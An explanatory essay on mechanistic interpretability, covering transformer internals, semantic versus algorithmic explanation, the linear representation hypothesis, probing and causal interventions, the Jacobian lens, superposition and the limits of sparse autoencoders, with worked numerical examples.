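# The assumptions behind mechanistic interpretability and the problem of joining its semantic and algorithmic explanations

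## Two kinds of explanation of a neural network

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of weights, which are numbers that an automatic training procedure adjusts. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a trained network by examining what happens inside it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this work to trying to recover human-readable source code from a compiled program.

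Researchers in the field look for both semantic and algorithmic explanations of a neural network. A semantic explanation describes what the network's internal states represent, such as a person's name or a part of speech. An algorithmic explanation describes the procedure the network carries out on its representations. Most of the work concerns foundation models, which are large networks that developers train on broad data and then use for many tasks. Researchers usually study language models with the transformer design.

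### What happens inside a transformer

A language model takes text and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Tokens are the words, punctuation marks or fragments of words into which software first cuts the text. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness" and turns into the identifiers 359, 71 and 66291. The model has a learned vector, a list of numbers, for each identifier. A typical early model such as GPT-2 adds to it a second vector for the token's place in the text. From then on, the model keeps one running vector, called the residual stream, for each token position.

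The rest of the transformer is a stack of layers, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part (the MLP, for multi-layer perceptron). Both parts take their input from the residual stream and add their output back to it. If h₀ is the starting vector at some position, and a and m are the outputs of the attention and MLP parts, then the state after three layers is

h₃ = h₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + a₃ + m₃

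This description leaves out a rescaling step, as does *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a large survey of the field. Elhage and colleagues described the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own and the layers affect one another only through it. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. Because the stream is a plain sum, a researcher can ask what a single component contributed.

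Attention moves information between positions. Each attention part contains several heads that work in parallel. For a given position, a head divides its attention among that position and all earlier ones. It then derives a vector from each of these positions, averages the vectors in proportion to the attention each position received, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. One set of weights determines how a head divides its attention and another determines what information it copies, so researchers can study the two separately.

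The MLP processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each result (the original transformer replaced negative numbers with zero), and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the size of the stream. The intermediate numbers are the activations of the layer's neurons, and a layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at the last position into one score per token in the vocabulary, and the model converts these scores into probabilities. The full computation from text to probabilities is called the forward pass.

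Anyone who has the weights can see all of this. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, point out that researchers can record every weight and activation, and they attribute the difficulty to complexity rather than opacity. They are discussing training, but the point also applies to the finished network. Keller and Eisenmann note that people already know a language model's hardware (logic gates), its software (a fixed series of matrix multiplications) and its training objective, which engineers wrote. Yet the models show capabilities that nobody managed to predict from those facts. As Barez and colleagues put it, people specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

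For this reason Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, call even networks with public weights "black boxes". They mean that a person who inspects such a network cannot easily tell what operations turn its inputs into its outputs. A printout of every number in a forward pass would be exact and complete, but someone who wanted to know how the model handles a slightly different sentence would still have to run it again.

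### One sentence, explained twice

A competent reader would continue the text "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses a longer version of this example. The task, called indirect object identification, comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied it in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher probability than the repeated name 99.3% of the time. The correct name's average probability was 49%, and most of the rest went to words that are neither name. The behaviour that needs explaining is therefore the model's strong ability to choose between the two names.

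A semantic explanation is a set of claims about what internal states stand for. Part of the residual stream at the position of "Juana" might stand for that name. A state at the second "Kristi" might stand for the fact that this name has occurred before, and a state at "to" might stand for the name the model is about to output. To count as an explanation, the claims must also cover how these states affect the output. *Talking Heads*, a study of two language models, describes a real example in which layers write features into small subspaces of the residual stream and later layers read them. One such mechanism suppresses selected items from the text.

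An algorithmic explanation is a procedure. Wang and colleagues proposed one with three steps:

1. Find all the names in the text (Juana, Kristi, Kristi).
2. Remove every name that occurs more than once.
3. Output the name that remains.

They also identified 26 attention heads that, they argued, carry out these steps.

Sutter and colleagues worked with a different algorithm for the same task, with a single inner variable that records the order of the names. Either the first-named person does the giving (the pattern ABAB, as in "Juana and Kristi … Juana gave it to Kristi") or the second-named person does (ABBA). The algorithm outputs the second name if the pattern is ABAB and the first name otherwise. On every ordinary sentence of the task, this gives the same answer as the three-step procedure that removes the duplicate, so testing on such sentences cannot distinguish the two. But they require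 different internal states, so choosing an algorithm commits a researcher to a claim about what the network represents. Read literally, the three-step procedure requires a state that stands for "Kristi is the repeated name", while the order procedure requires one that stands for "the second-named person is the giver", whoever that is.

To find out which state is there, researchers use interventions, in which they change an internal activation in the middle of a forward pass and let the rest of the pass proceed as usual. One intervention, ablation, removes a component's contribution by setting its output to zero or to its average over some set of inputs. Wang and colleagues preferred averages because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may depend on the usual value. Another intervention, patching, replaces an activation with the one the same component computed on another input.

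Patching could distinguish between the two algorithms above. Suppose a researcher has found the state that drives the choice of name in the mango sentence, and she replaces it with the corresponding state from "Kristi and Juana found a mango. Juana gave it to". If the state represents the repeated name, it now represents Juana, and the model should output "Kristi". If it represents the order of the names, the replacement changes nothing, because the second-named person is the giver in both sentences, and the model should still output "Juana". The test works only if she has found the right state and can replace it without disturbing anything else, which is much of the difficulty in practice.

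### Where the two kinds sit among Marr's levels

The idea that one system can have several correct explanations is older than language models. In 1982 the vision neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of analysis for an information-processing system. The computational level concerns what problem the system solves and why. The algorithmic level concerns how the system represents its inputs and outputs and the procedure that turns one into the other. The implementation level concerns the physical parts that carry out the procedure.

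*Marr's Levels of Analysis*, a page of course notes from the University of Edinburgh, summarizes Marr's example of a cash register. At the computational level, the register follows the theory of addition, so, for example, the order of the items doesn't affect the total. At the algorithmic level, it adds the least significant digits first and carries when a sum exceeds nine. At the implementation level, it consists of wires and transistors. Each level only partly determines the one below it, since a register could follow the same theory with a different procedure, or run the same procedure on different parts.

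We can learn about a language model at the computational level without examining its internals. In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) describe a result predicted from the training objective alone. A system that learned to predict likely text should do better when the correct answer is likely text, even on tasks where likelihood should be irrelevant. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often. This explains the failure but not how the model counts.

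Davies and Khakzar place both semantic and algorithmic explanation at Marr's middle level. Earlier writers had applied Marr's levels to machine learning by describing the training process: the goal is to maximise a reward, the algorithm is the learning algorithm, and the implementation is the choice of architecture and settings. Davies and Khakzar object that this does not explain what a trained network represents or does. They also argue that, without interpretation, the middle level of a trained network has only trivial contents, with the embedding vectors as the representations and the forward pass as the algorithm. That description is true of every transformer on every task, including the mango sentence. Semantic interpretation is meant to replace "embedding vectors" with the properties the vectors encode, and algorithmic interpretation to replace "the forward pass" with a procedure specific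 to the behaviour.

Researchers divide the levels differently. Ku and colleagues put neurons, circuits (parts of the network's computation graph that produce some behaviour), patching and related tools at the implementation level, alongside brain imaging and single-cell recordings. For the algorithmic level they rely mainly on behaviour, such as error patterns and similarity judgements. The disagreement is partly about what counts as the physical system. Ku and colleagues take it to be the network's units and weights, while Keller and Eisenmann, when they discuss what a language model runs on, mean the computer's logic gates.

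The stricter placement has some merit, though. The statement "These 26 heads matter for this task" only identifies parts of the network. It becomes an algorithmic explanation when someone adds what the heads compute and on what. Davies and Khakzar's taxonomy is more useful here because it separates representation from procedure, which raises the question of how to join them. Their candidate for a common framework is causal abstraction, which compares interventions on a network with interventions on a proposed algorithm.

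### What "mechanistic" means

Davies and Khakzar introduced new terms because mechanistic interpretability is usually described as reverse engineering, which plainly covers the search for algorithms, but they found it less clear how the study of representations fits in. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, traced the confusion to the history of the word. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 to distinguish the analysis of circuits from saliency methods, which highlight the parts of an input that most influence the output. For the mango sentence, a saliency method might highlight the three names, but it would not show what the network does between reading the names and producing the answer.

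Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four current uses:

- In the narrow technical sense, research is mechanistic if it explains a network through causal mechanisms at the level of its intermediate states.
- In the broad technical sense, any description of a model's internals qualifies, causal or otherwise.
- In the narrow cultural sense, the word refers to work from a particular community, which grew up largely around AI safety.
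- In the broad cultural sense, it covers all interpretability research.

Some researchers want an even narrower technical sense that requires a complete causal pathway from input to output, which would exclude most of the field's early results. From here on, "mechanistic" has the narrow technical sense, which doesn't require a complete pathway. A classifier that predicts from the residual stream whether a name has occurred before is then evidence for a mechanistic claim, but the claim itself is that the state it detects affects the answer.

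### Three working assumptions

Simon and colleagues note that even in this sense the word has no agreed formal definition. They say many researchers share the informal working assumptions that networks encode the state of internal variables in their activations, that successive layers transform and combine these variables in structured circuits, and that the circuits together implement algorithms people can describe and understand at some level.

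Semantic explanation depends on the assumption about variables. It would fail for the mango sentence if no state in the network represented the repetition of a name or the order of the names, and the right answer came from many small influences with no separate meaning. The assumption about circuits connects the two kinds of explanation by treating the variables as the inputs and outputs of identifiable operations. Algorithmic explanation also requires a description that people can follow. Even if the other assumptions held, a researcher might trace every relevant component and find no summary much shorter than the trace. Barez and colleagues cite recent doubts about whether all of a network's meaningful computations can be described faithfully in natural language.

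These assumptions are too loose to test as they stand, and the methods in use rely on stricter ones. Simon and colleagues list four: features correspond to directions in activation space (linear representability); features and circuits sit in particular parts of the model (locality); each is active or relevant on only a small fraction of inputs (sparsity); and complex computations are built from simpler modules (compositionality). If one of these stricter assumptions is wrong, a researcher can draw the wrong conclusion about the broader ones. For instance, a linear probe is a small classifier that can detect a property only if the network encodes it linearly. If the probe finds no trace of the repeated name at the second "Kristi", the network may have no such variable, or it may store the variable in a form the probe cannot detect.

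## The assumption that concepts are stored as directions

Researchers who use linear probes usually justify them with the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that a network encodes properties as directions in activation space or as flat subspaces such as planes. A residual-stream state in GPT-2 small has 768 entries, so it is a point in a 768-dimensional space. If one direction in that space stands for "this name has occurred before", the state at the second "Kristi" should lie further along it than the state at "Juana", whatever else the two states contain.

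The idea is older than transformers. In 2013 researchers examined the word vectors of a recurrent network, which reads text one token at a time and updates a single state. The vectors satisfied equations such as king − queen ≈ man − woman, as if one fixed vector separated male words from female ones. Later results were less consistent. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) reports that GloVe, a later set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies in one test but under 30% in a larger one.

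### Reading a property and controlling it

In its weak form, the hypothesis is that a network represents some of the properties it uses as directions. In its strong form, it represents all of them that way. A single counterexample refutes the strong form. It is hard to see what could refute the weak form, since a defender can always reply that the counterexample wasn't one of the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim to name one property, one model, one place in the model and one distribution of inputs. Write h(x) for the activation at that place on input x, and y(x) for the value of the property. The network represents the property linearly if there are a matrix W and a vector b such that

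average over x of loss(W h(x) + b, y(x)) ≤ ε

The loss measures how wrong the prediction is, and ε is the error the researcher will tolerate. For a yes-or-no property, W has a single row w, and the prediction depends only on how far h(x) lies along w.

This defines linear reading. Linear control is the separate claim that adding some vector v to h(x) changes the model's output in the way a change in the property would. The vector that reads a property can differ from the one that controls it. Suppose a repeated name shifts the state by (1, 1), and the second coordinate also varies for unrelated reasons. The best probe is then w = (1, 0), which leaves out the noisy coordinate. But adding (1, 0) to a state supplies only half of the shift that a repeated name produces, and a later component that depends on the second coordinate won't respond. Lee and colleagues note that a 2024 theory unites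 reading and control under a suitable way of measuring angles, but only for the final layer.

Even if a model stores features linearly, a linear decoder may not recover them easily. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) treats linear storage and linear reading as separate assumptions and proves a gap between what linear and non-linear decoders can recover. This gap matters when a layer holds more features than it has dimensions (superposition).

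### What a probe can establish

To probe for repeated names, a researcher collects sentences and labels each name as new or repeated. She runs the model on the sentences, records the activation at each name in one layer, and trains the probe to predict the label from the activation alone. Then she tests the probe on new sentences. If it predicts well, she concludes that the layer encodes whether a name is repeated. Davies and Khakzar describe an influential argument of this kind about BERT, a Google language model from 2018. Probe accuracies across its layers suggested that BERT detects surface features of text first, then syntax, then meaning.

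Such a conclusion requires the probe's form to match the encoding. A non-linear probe can detect encodings that a linear one misses, but it may learn the task on its own instead of reading the answer from the model. Davies and Khakzar give the extreme case of captioning systems that train a language model to describe pictures from the output of a frozen image encoder. The language model is formally a probe on the encoder, but nobody would credit the encoder with the language model's grammar.

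Control tasks, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced in 2019, measure how much a probe learns by itself. The researcher keeps the activations but replaces the real labels with arbitrary ones, so that "mango", for example, always belongs to category 7 and "found" to category 2. The network cannot have learned these categories. A probe that predicts them well has memorised a list of words, and it could have done the same with the real labels. Researchers therefore look at how far a probe's accuracy on the real task exceeds its accuracy on the control. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes and small non-linear ones were about equally good at predicting parts of speech, but the non-linear ones were much better at the control task, so their accuracy on parts of speech was weaker evidence about the network.

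The researcher must also choose the right property to probe for. OthelloGPT is a small transformer trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear probes on its activations reached only 62–75% accuracy when classifying whether a square held a black or a white disc, but 99% when classifying whether the disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. Working out a disc's colour from its owner requires combining that with whose turn it is, and a linear probe cannot compute the combination even if both parts are available to it. A poor result from a linear probe is thus weak evidence that the network uses a non-linear code, unless somebody has tried other descriptions of the property.

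A property that a probe can predict may play no part in the model's behaviour. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that refuses harmful requests. If activations in some layer predict refusal, that layer may cause the refusal, or an earlier layer may encode something else that affects both the activations and the refusal. The paper cites cases in which a probe was highly accurate but adding its direction to the activations did not reliably change behaviour.

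### Removing a property to see whether it matters

Causal probing tries to close this gap by using probes to design interventions. In amnesic probing, which Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, the researcher removes a property from the activations and measures how the model's predictions change. To remove it, they used iterative nullspace projection, a method that Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues had published a year earlier. The researcher trains a linear probe, scales its weight vector w to length 1, and replaces every activation h with

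h′ = h − (w · h) w

This flattens the space along w, so the old probe now gives the same answer for every input. She trains a new probe on what is left, removes its direction too, and repeats this until new probes do no better than chance.

Suppose a layer had only two dimensions. The first coordinate is +1 for a repeated name and −1 for a new one. The second is +1 if the name is a grammatical subject and −1 if it isn't. If the probe learns w = (1, 0), the projection sets the first coordinate to zero, so a repeated subject at (1, 1) and a new subject at (−1, 1) both land on (0, 1). The projected vectors no longer distinguish repeated names from new ones, but they still show whether a name is a subject.

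Now suppose that 90% of the training examples are either repeated subjects or new non-subjects. Grammar then helps to predict repetition, and the probe may learn a slanted direction such as w = (0.8, 0.6). For the repeated subject, w · h = 1.4, and the projection moves it to (1, 1) − 1.4 × (0.8, 0.6) = (−0.12, 0.16). The new non-subject at (−1, −1) moves to (0.12, −0.16). These points are close together but still differ, so a second probe can be right on 90% of the examples. Projecting out its direction as well removes the only remaining dimension and sends every state to (0, 0), which erases the information about grammar along with the information about repetition.

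A removal is complete if it leaves nothing of the target property, and selective if it leaves everything else unchanged. In the slanted case, one round of projection is incomplete and two rounds are not selective. Real layers have far more than two dimensions, but the problem can still arise because properties of text correlate. In 2025, Marc Canby and colleagues measured completeness and selectivity for several kinds of causal probing and found a trade-off between them in every method. If a removal is incomplete, the model may keep using what remains, which makes the property look unimportant. If it is not selective, the model may fail because it has lost something else. Elazar and colleagues partly controlled for general damage by also removing the same number of random directions.

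*Amnesic Probing* found that a probe's accuracy in predicting a property from BERT's activations was a poor guide to how much BERT's word predictions suffered when that property was removed. It also found that linear probes could sometimes recover a property in later layers after it had been removed from an earlier one. The projection used to remove the property may have left a non-linear trace that later layers made linear again, or attention may have brought the information back from other positions. The model may therefore use a property even if removing it from one layer has little effect.

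### Circles, spirals and shells

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong form "almost certainly false" for transformer language models, but accepts that directions approximate many properties over a useful range. The best-known counterexample is in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024). Engels, Michaud and colleagues found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, and the months of the year in another. A single direction could not represent the circle of days, because a line running from Monday to Sunday would put those two neighbouring days at opposite ends. They also reported that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circles in calculations, such as working out which day comes two days after a given day.

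However, a circle lies in a plane, which is a flat subspace. The weekday circle is therefore compatible with the broader version of the hypothesis, although it refutes the claim that every property is one direction. Linear probes also work on it, since a straight line can separate any one of the seven days from the other six, so a researcher who ran only linear probes might never notice the circle.

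Recurrent networks provide a more serious exception. According to Lee and colleagues, Róbert Csordás and colleagues found in 2024 that these networks can encode a token's position in concentric shells. The distance from the centre encodes the position, so no flat cut separates an inner shell from an outer one. The survey also lists spiral arrangements of numbers in language models that do two-digit addition.

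Researchers now dispute how much can be inferred from such shapes. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) retested the weekday circle in three models. Researchers find this circle by averaging the activations for each day and drawing a smooth curve through the seven averages, so the curve between Monday and Tuesday is a guess. Engels and colleagues had suggested that this part of the curve represents the time of day, because phrases such as "early morning" shifted the activation towards the previous day. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the shift in Llama 3.1 8B but found that it was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size.

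They then gave the model sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the weekday's state up to halfway along the curve to the next or previous day. The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours, whereas a push of the same size in a direction outside the weekday plane changed it by one to two hours. The time of day therefore has something close to its own direction. When they moved the state around the curve in an early layer, the output barely changed near each day but changed quickly between days, as one would expect of seven separate states.

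This weakens the case for a continuous curved code, but not the finding that the days occupy a plane. Gupta and colleagues note that weekdays are discrete, and that a property such as colour might behave differently. They also cite a 2026 result by Sheridan Feucht and colleagues that a model can arrange a cyclic concept in a circle without using the circle in its computation. The shape of a representation therefore needs the same causal test as a probe's direction.

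### Whether the architecture forces linear structure

Linear tools work surprisingly well on transformers, given how many non-linear steps a transformer contains. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that the transformer's design makes this nearly unavoidable. The matrix an attention head uses to copy information and the final matrix that produces the token scores are both linear interfaces. If such an interface recovers the property "France" from every context that expresses it, including "the country of the Eiffel Tower", then there is a vector w for which w · h has the same value in all those contexts, where h is the model's internal state. These states can differ only in directions perpendicular to w, so the part that matters for the property lies in a subspace that does not depend on context.

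Saurez and colleagues apply their theorem only to features that a linear interface can recover, so the conclusion that these features have a linear form follows almost immediately from the premise. It remains open whether all the features a network uses are of this kind. The non-linear neurons in MLPs give a reason to doubt it. For example, the outputs of one neuron that computes max(0, x) and another that computes max(0, −x) add up to |x|, the distance from zero, which no linear function of x can compute. Later layers can therefore use a shell-like code, in which a feature depends on this distance. Saurez and colleagues also say that their theorem may not hold for features involved in non-linear gating, such as those that determine where an attention head attends.

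Their own experiment supports this doubt. They trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97, with an MLP in place of the final matrix. The network reached about 95% accuracy on held-out problems, while a linear probe on the states fed to that MLP reached about 20%. In some runs the network arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded in those runs. They take these results as evidence that linear readouts make representations linear. But MLPs read the residual stream in every layer of an ordinary transformer, so the experiment also suggests that intermediate layers have some freedom to use nonlinear codes.

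Of the counterexamples, the weekday circle is consistent with the theorem, which allows a subspace of up to six dimensions for seven values. The theorem therefore does not support the one-direction version of the strong form. It does not apply to the onion-like codes, because they occur in recurrent networks and the theorem covers only transformers.

Two patterns in Lee and colleagues' survey are harder to explain by architecture alone. First, when two related items often occur together in the training data, such as a country and its capital, a linear map takes the model's state for the first item to its state for the second. Researchers found no such map for pairs that seldom occur together, such as a company and its chief executive, even though both kinds of fact pass through the same interfaces. Second, most experiments find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. If the linear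 readout at the end were the main cause, the structure should be clearest in the final layer.

However, Saurez and colleagues provide good evidence for the weak form. They used a model's own state for a class name as the direction for that class, with no training. In Llama 3 8B, the best attention head sorted descriptions of animals into six classes with 84% accuracy. For six emotions, accuracy was 52%, well above chance but with errors in nearly half the cases.

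### The Jacobian lens

Probes can find only properties that somebody thought to look for. A lens instead translates an activation into a ranked list of words from the model's vocabulary. The oldest version, the logit lens, applies the model's final matrix to an intermediate state. It works in late layers but less well in earlier ones, where the network uses different directions. In July 2026 Anthropic published a corrected version, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

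Take the residual-stream state at layer ℓ and position t, change it very slightly, and let the forward pass continue. The final-layer states at position t and at all later positions shift a little in response. For a small enough change, the shift is a linear function of the change, and a matrix of derivatives called the Jacobian describes it. This matrix differs from one input to the next. The researchers therefore averaged it over starting positions t, over all positions t′ from t onward, and over 1,000 prompts:

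J_ℓ = average over prompts, t and t′ ≥ t of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

An average of matrices is another matrix, so each layer gets a single linear map, however non-linear the network is. A state h is read by multiplying it by J_ℓ, rescaling the result, and applying the model's final matrix to get a score for every token. A high score means that, across many contexts, a little more of what h contains would make the model more likely to produce that token, now or later. The averaging removes whatever is peculiar to one prompt, but it also builds in the assumption that a token has one direction per layer that works in most contexts.

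Most of the experiments used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the state's component along the "spider" direction with one along the "ant" direction, the model answered 6 instead of 8. Across 50 prompts with an unspoken middle step, such swaps produced the intended new answer 70% of the time. Swapping the middle step took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer did, as one would expect if the model works out the animal first. This is evidence against the objection that the "spider" direction simply includes a component along "8".

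The lens also revealed a clear case in which a property was readable but the model didn't use it. The researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French". When asked to name the language, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it chose Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens in all these tasks, so a probe would have given the same result each time.

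These word directions never account for more than 10% of the variance of the network's activations, but they have a large influence on what the model can report. The researchers split the model's representations of various concepts into the part that lens directions capture and the remainder. They then asked the model to think of, for example, a sport, and tried to replace its choice. Swapping the captured part brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, and swapping the remainder did so in 5%. The model also uses the remainder, since it still parsed and classified text well with its strongest lens directions removed, but the lens reveals little about this part.

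*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic invited an outside researcher to write, found the experiments on middle steps convincing and replicated several results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. The reviewer expects the lens to miss some concepts and report others falsely, and considers it better for generating hypotheses than for confirming them. The reviewer also places it firmly on the semantic side, because it shows which variables a model holds but mostly not how the model computes them. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* tested a much smaller model and found that the logit lens ranked the correct answer higher than the J-lens did in all 11 layers tested. It is unclear whether the small model, the test or the method caused the failure.

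Some of the noise comes from the averaging, because certain positions contribute erratic derivatives. In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey described an improved version, the J++ lens, in *Circuits Updates*. It groups the activations in each layer into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each cluster, and combines the Jacobians with learned weights, which mostly discard the bad clusters. It also borrows a technique from another variant, the R-lens, that holds some non-linear factors constant when computing derivatives, according to *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*. In their tests, the J++ lens found the middle steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original. It is still one linear map per layer, so it cannot give a word different directions in different contexts.

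## The choice of unit: neurons, learned features or parts of the weights

A probe or lens reads one property at a time from a state. To explain the whole state at "to" in the mango sentence, a researcher has to split it into parts and work out what each part does, and mathematics alone doesn't determine the split. The vector (3, 4) is 3 steps along (1, 0) plus 4 steps along (0, 1), and also 5 steps along (0.6, 0.8). If the network stores a single property along (0.6, 0.8), reading the coordinates separately spreads that property across two numbers that are hard to interpret separately. Both kinds of explanation depend on this choice of parts, or units, because a semantic explanation gives each unit a meaning and an algorithmic explanation describes what the network does with the units.

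The coordinates of the residual stream are a poor choice of unit because nothing in the network's structure distinguishes them from any other set of coordinates. Rotating the whole stream doesn't change the network's outputs if every matrix that reads from it or writes to it is rotated to match (the rescaling step also needs a small adjustment). Rotating the neurons' values just before the MLP's nonlinear function would change the result, because the MLP applies that function to each value separately. This makes training more likely to line up meaningful properties with individual neurons, but doesn't guarantee it.

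### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Early researchers started with neurons, but many of the neurons they examined seemed to respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Another, in a small language model, responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. When one is active, researchers can't tell from that neuron alone which of its meanings applies.

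The leading explanation was superposition. On this hypothesis, a network that has more features to store than it has dimensions gives each feature its own direction and lets the directions overlap. Suppose a layer has two dimensions and three features. The best it can do is to spread the directions evenly around a circle:

f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The cosine between any two of these is −0.5. If the features have strengths x₁, x₂ and x₃, the state is h = x₁f₁ + x₂f₂ + x₃f₃, and a later component that reads the first feature with a dot product gets

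f₁ · h = x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 0.5x₃

The last two terms are interference. If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A neuron that replaces negative numbers with zero turns these into 1, 0 and 0, which are the correct strengths. If the first two features are both active at strength 1, the readings after that step are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so both features are detected at half their strength. If the first feature stays at strength 1 but the second has a strength of only 0.4, the second feature's reading is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, which becomes 0, so the feature is missed. If all three are active at strength 1, the vectors add up to (0, 0), so every reading is 0 and none of the features is detected.

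How much this matters depends on how often features are active together. If each of the three features is active on half of all inputs, independently of the others, then half of all inputs have at least two active features. If each is active on 1% of inputs, only about 0.03% of inputs do, or about one in a hundred of those with any active feature. A network that kept two features at right angles and dropped the third would make an error whenever the third occurred, which is on 1% of inputs. Superposition is therefore a good trade-off when features are sparse.

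Random directions overlap less as the number of dimensions grows. In the 768-dimensional residual stream of GPT-2 small, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.04 in absolute value, so the stream can hold many more than 768 directions that interfere little with one another, provided that few are active at once.

Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons, because directions that outnumber the neurons can't each have their own neuron. But polysemantic neurons don't imply superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three ways neurons can be polysemantic without it. The simplest is a network that stores two features in two neurons along the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). These directions are at right angles, so the features don't interfere, yet both neurons respond to both features. The other two are non-linear codes and representations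 that have no separate features.

### Sparse autoencoders

If superposition is the problem, the natural remedy is to recover the overlapping directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that tries to do this from a large sample of recorded activations. It has a dictionary of m entries, each with a direction dᵢ of length 1, and m is usually many times the number of dimensions. For each activation h it computes a list of strengths z and then a reconstruction ĥ:

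z = ReLU(W h + c)

ĥ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W, c, b and the directions to minimise

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

averaged over the sample. The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second penalises active entries, and λ sets the exchange rate between the two. Some newer versions drop the second term and simply keep the k largest strengths. After training, a researcher looks at the texts on which an entry is active and gives it a label, such as "female first name".

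An SAE succeeds only if the network's features meet four conditions:

- They are sparse, so that few are active on any input. A property that is relevant to every token gets penalised everywhere.
- They are linear. A dictionary can cover the weekday circle, for example, but only by using several entries for one variable.
- They are atomic, meaning that the network doesn't also use combinations of them as units. It might store "mango" as the sum of "fruit", "tropical" and "sweet" and have some circuits that respond to the sum and others that respond to the parts. A dictionary with the parts would then hide "mango", and one with "mango" would hide the parts.
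- The dictionary captures them completely. Whatever is missing from ĥ is missing from any explanation built on the entries.

The encoder is also limited because it has only one linear step and a cut-off. In the three-feature example, each state has a unique, correct sparse description, but no choice of W and c gives the right strengths for every combination of one or two active features.

### Where the dictionaries fall short

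Two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same entries if those entries are the network's own units. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. In dictionaries of about 131,000 entries for an MLP in Llama 3 8B, the SAEs shared only 30% of their entries. Each dictionary may have found a different part of a much larger set of real features, but a researcher with one dictionary can't tell which part it contains. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating the entries as a useful way to divide up the activations, rather than as a complete list of what the model uses.

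The loss causes another problem. Suppose a model represents "this is a name" along a direction n and "this is Kristi" along a perpendicular direction k, both at strength 1. An SAE with entries for n and k incurs a penalty of 2λ on every "Kristi". Replacing k with an entry along n + k reduces the penalty to about 1.41λ with equally good reconstruction, because one activation of 1.41 replaces two activations of 1. Training therefore favours a "name" entry that is inactive on "Kristi", although Kristi is a name. David Chanin and colleagues named this feature absorption in 2024. They found it in entries that seemed to detect a word's first letter but were inactive on some words that began with it. A label based on the texts where an entry is active won't reveal such gaps.

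Larger dictionaries also tend to split features, for instance by replacing "name" with "name in a recipe" and "name in a court report". *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, May 2026) measured this for transcoders, which are dictionaries trained to imitate an MLP instead of copying its activations. As the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 32,000 entries, the number in use rose roughly in proportion, and most of the extra entries were confirmed to be pieces of old features. If the network had a fixed stock of units and the method found them, the number in use should level off. Barez and colleagues also fault SAEs for dead entries, which never activate, and for entries that duplicate one another.

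The reconstructions also lose information the model needs. Researchers usually measure this by replacing h with ĥ during a forward pass and recording how much the model's loss on next-token prediction rises. The rise can look small, but Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, argued that it should be converted into training compute, since late in training even a small fall in loss takes a lot of compute. By his estimate, inserting one of the best SAEs of the time at a single layer typically reduced a model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the compute. Bushnaq and colleagues cite a similar figure for GPT-4, where inserting an SAE with 16 million entries at one layer reduced the model to the level of one trained with 10% of the compute. This does not mean that the SAE's dictionary misses 90% of the features, but it is hard to call it complete.

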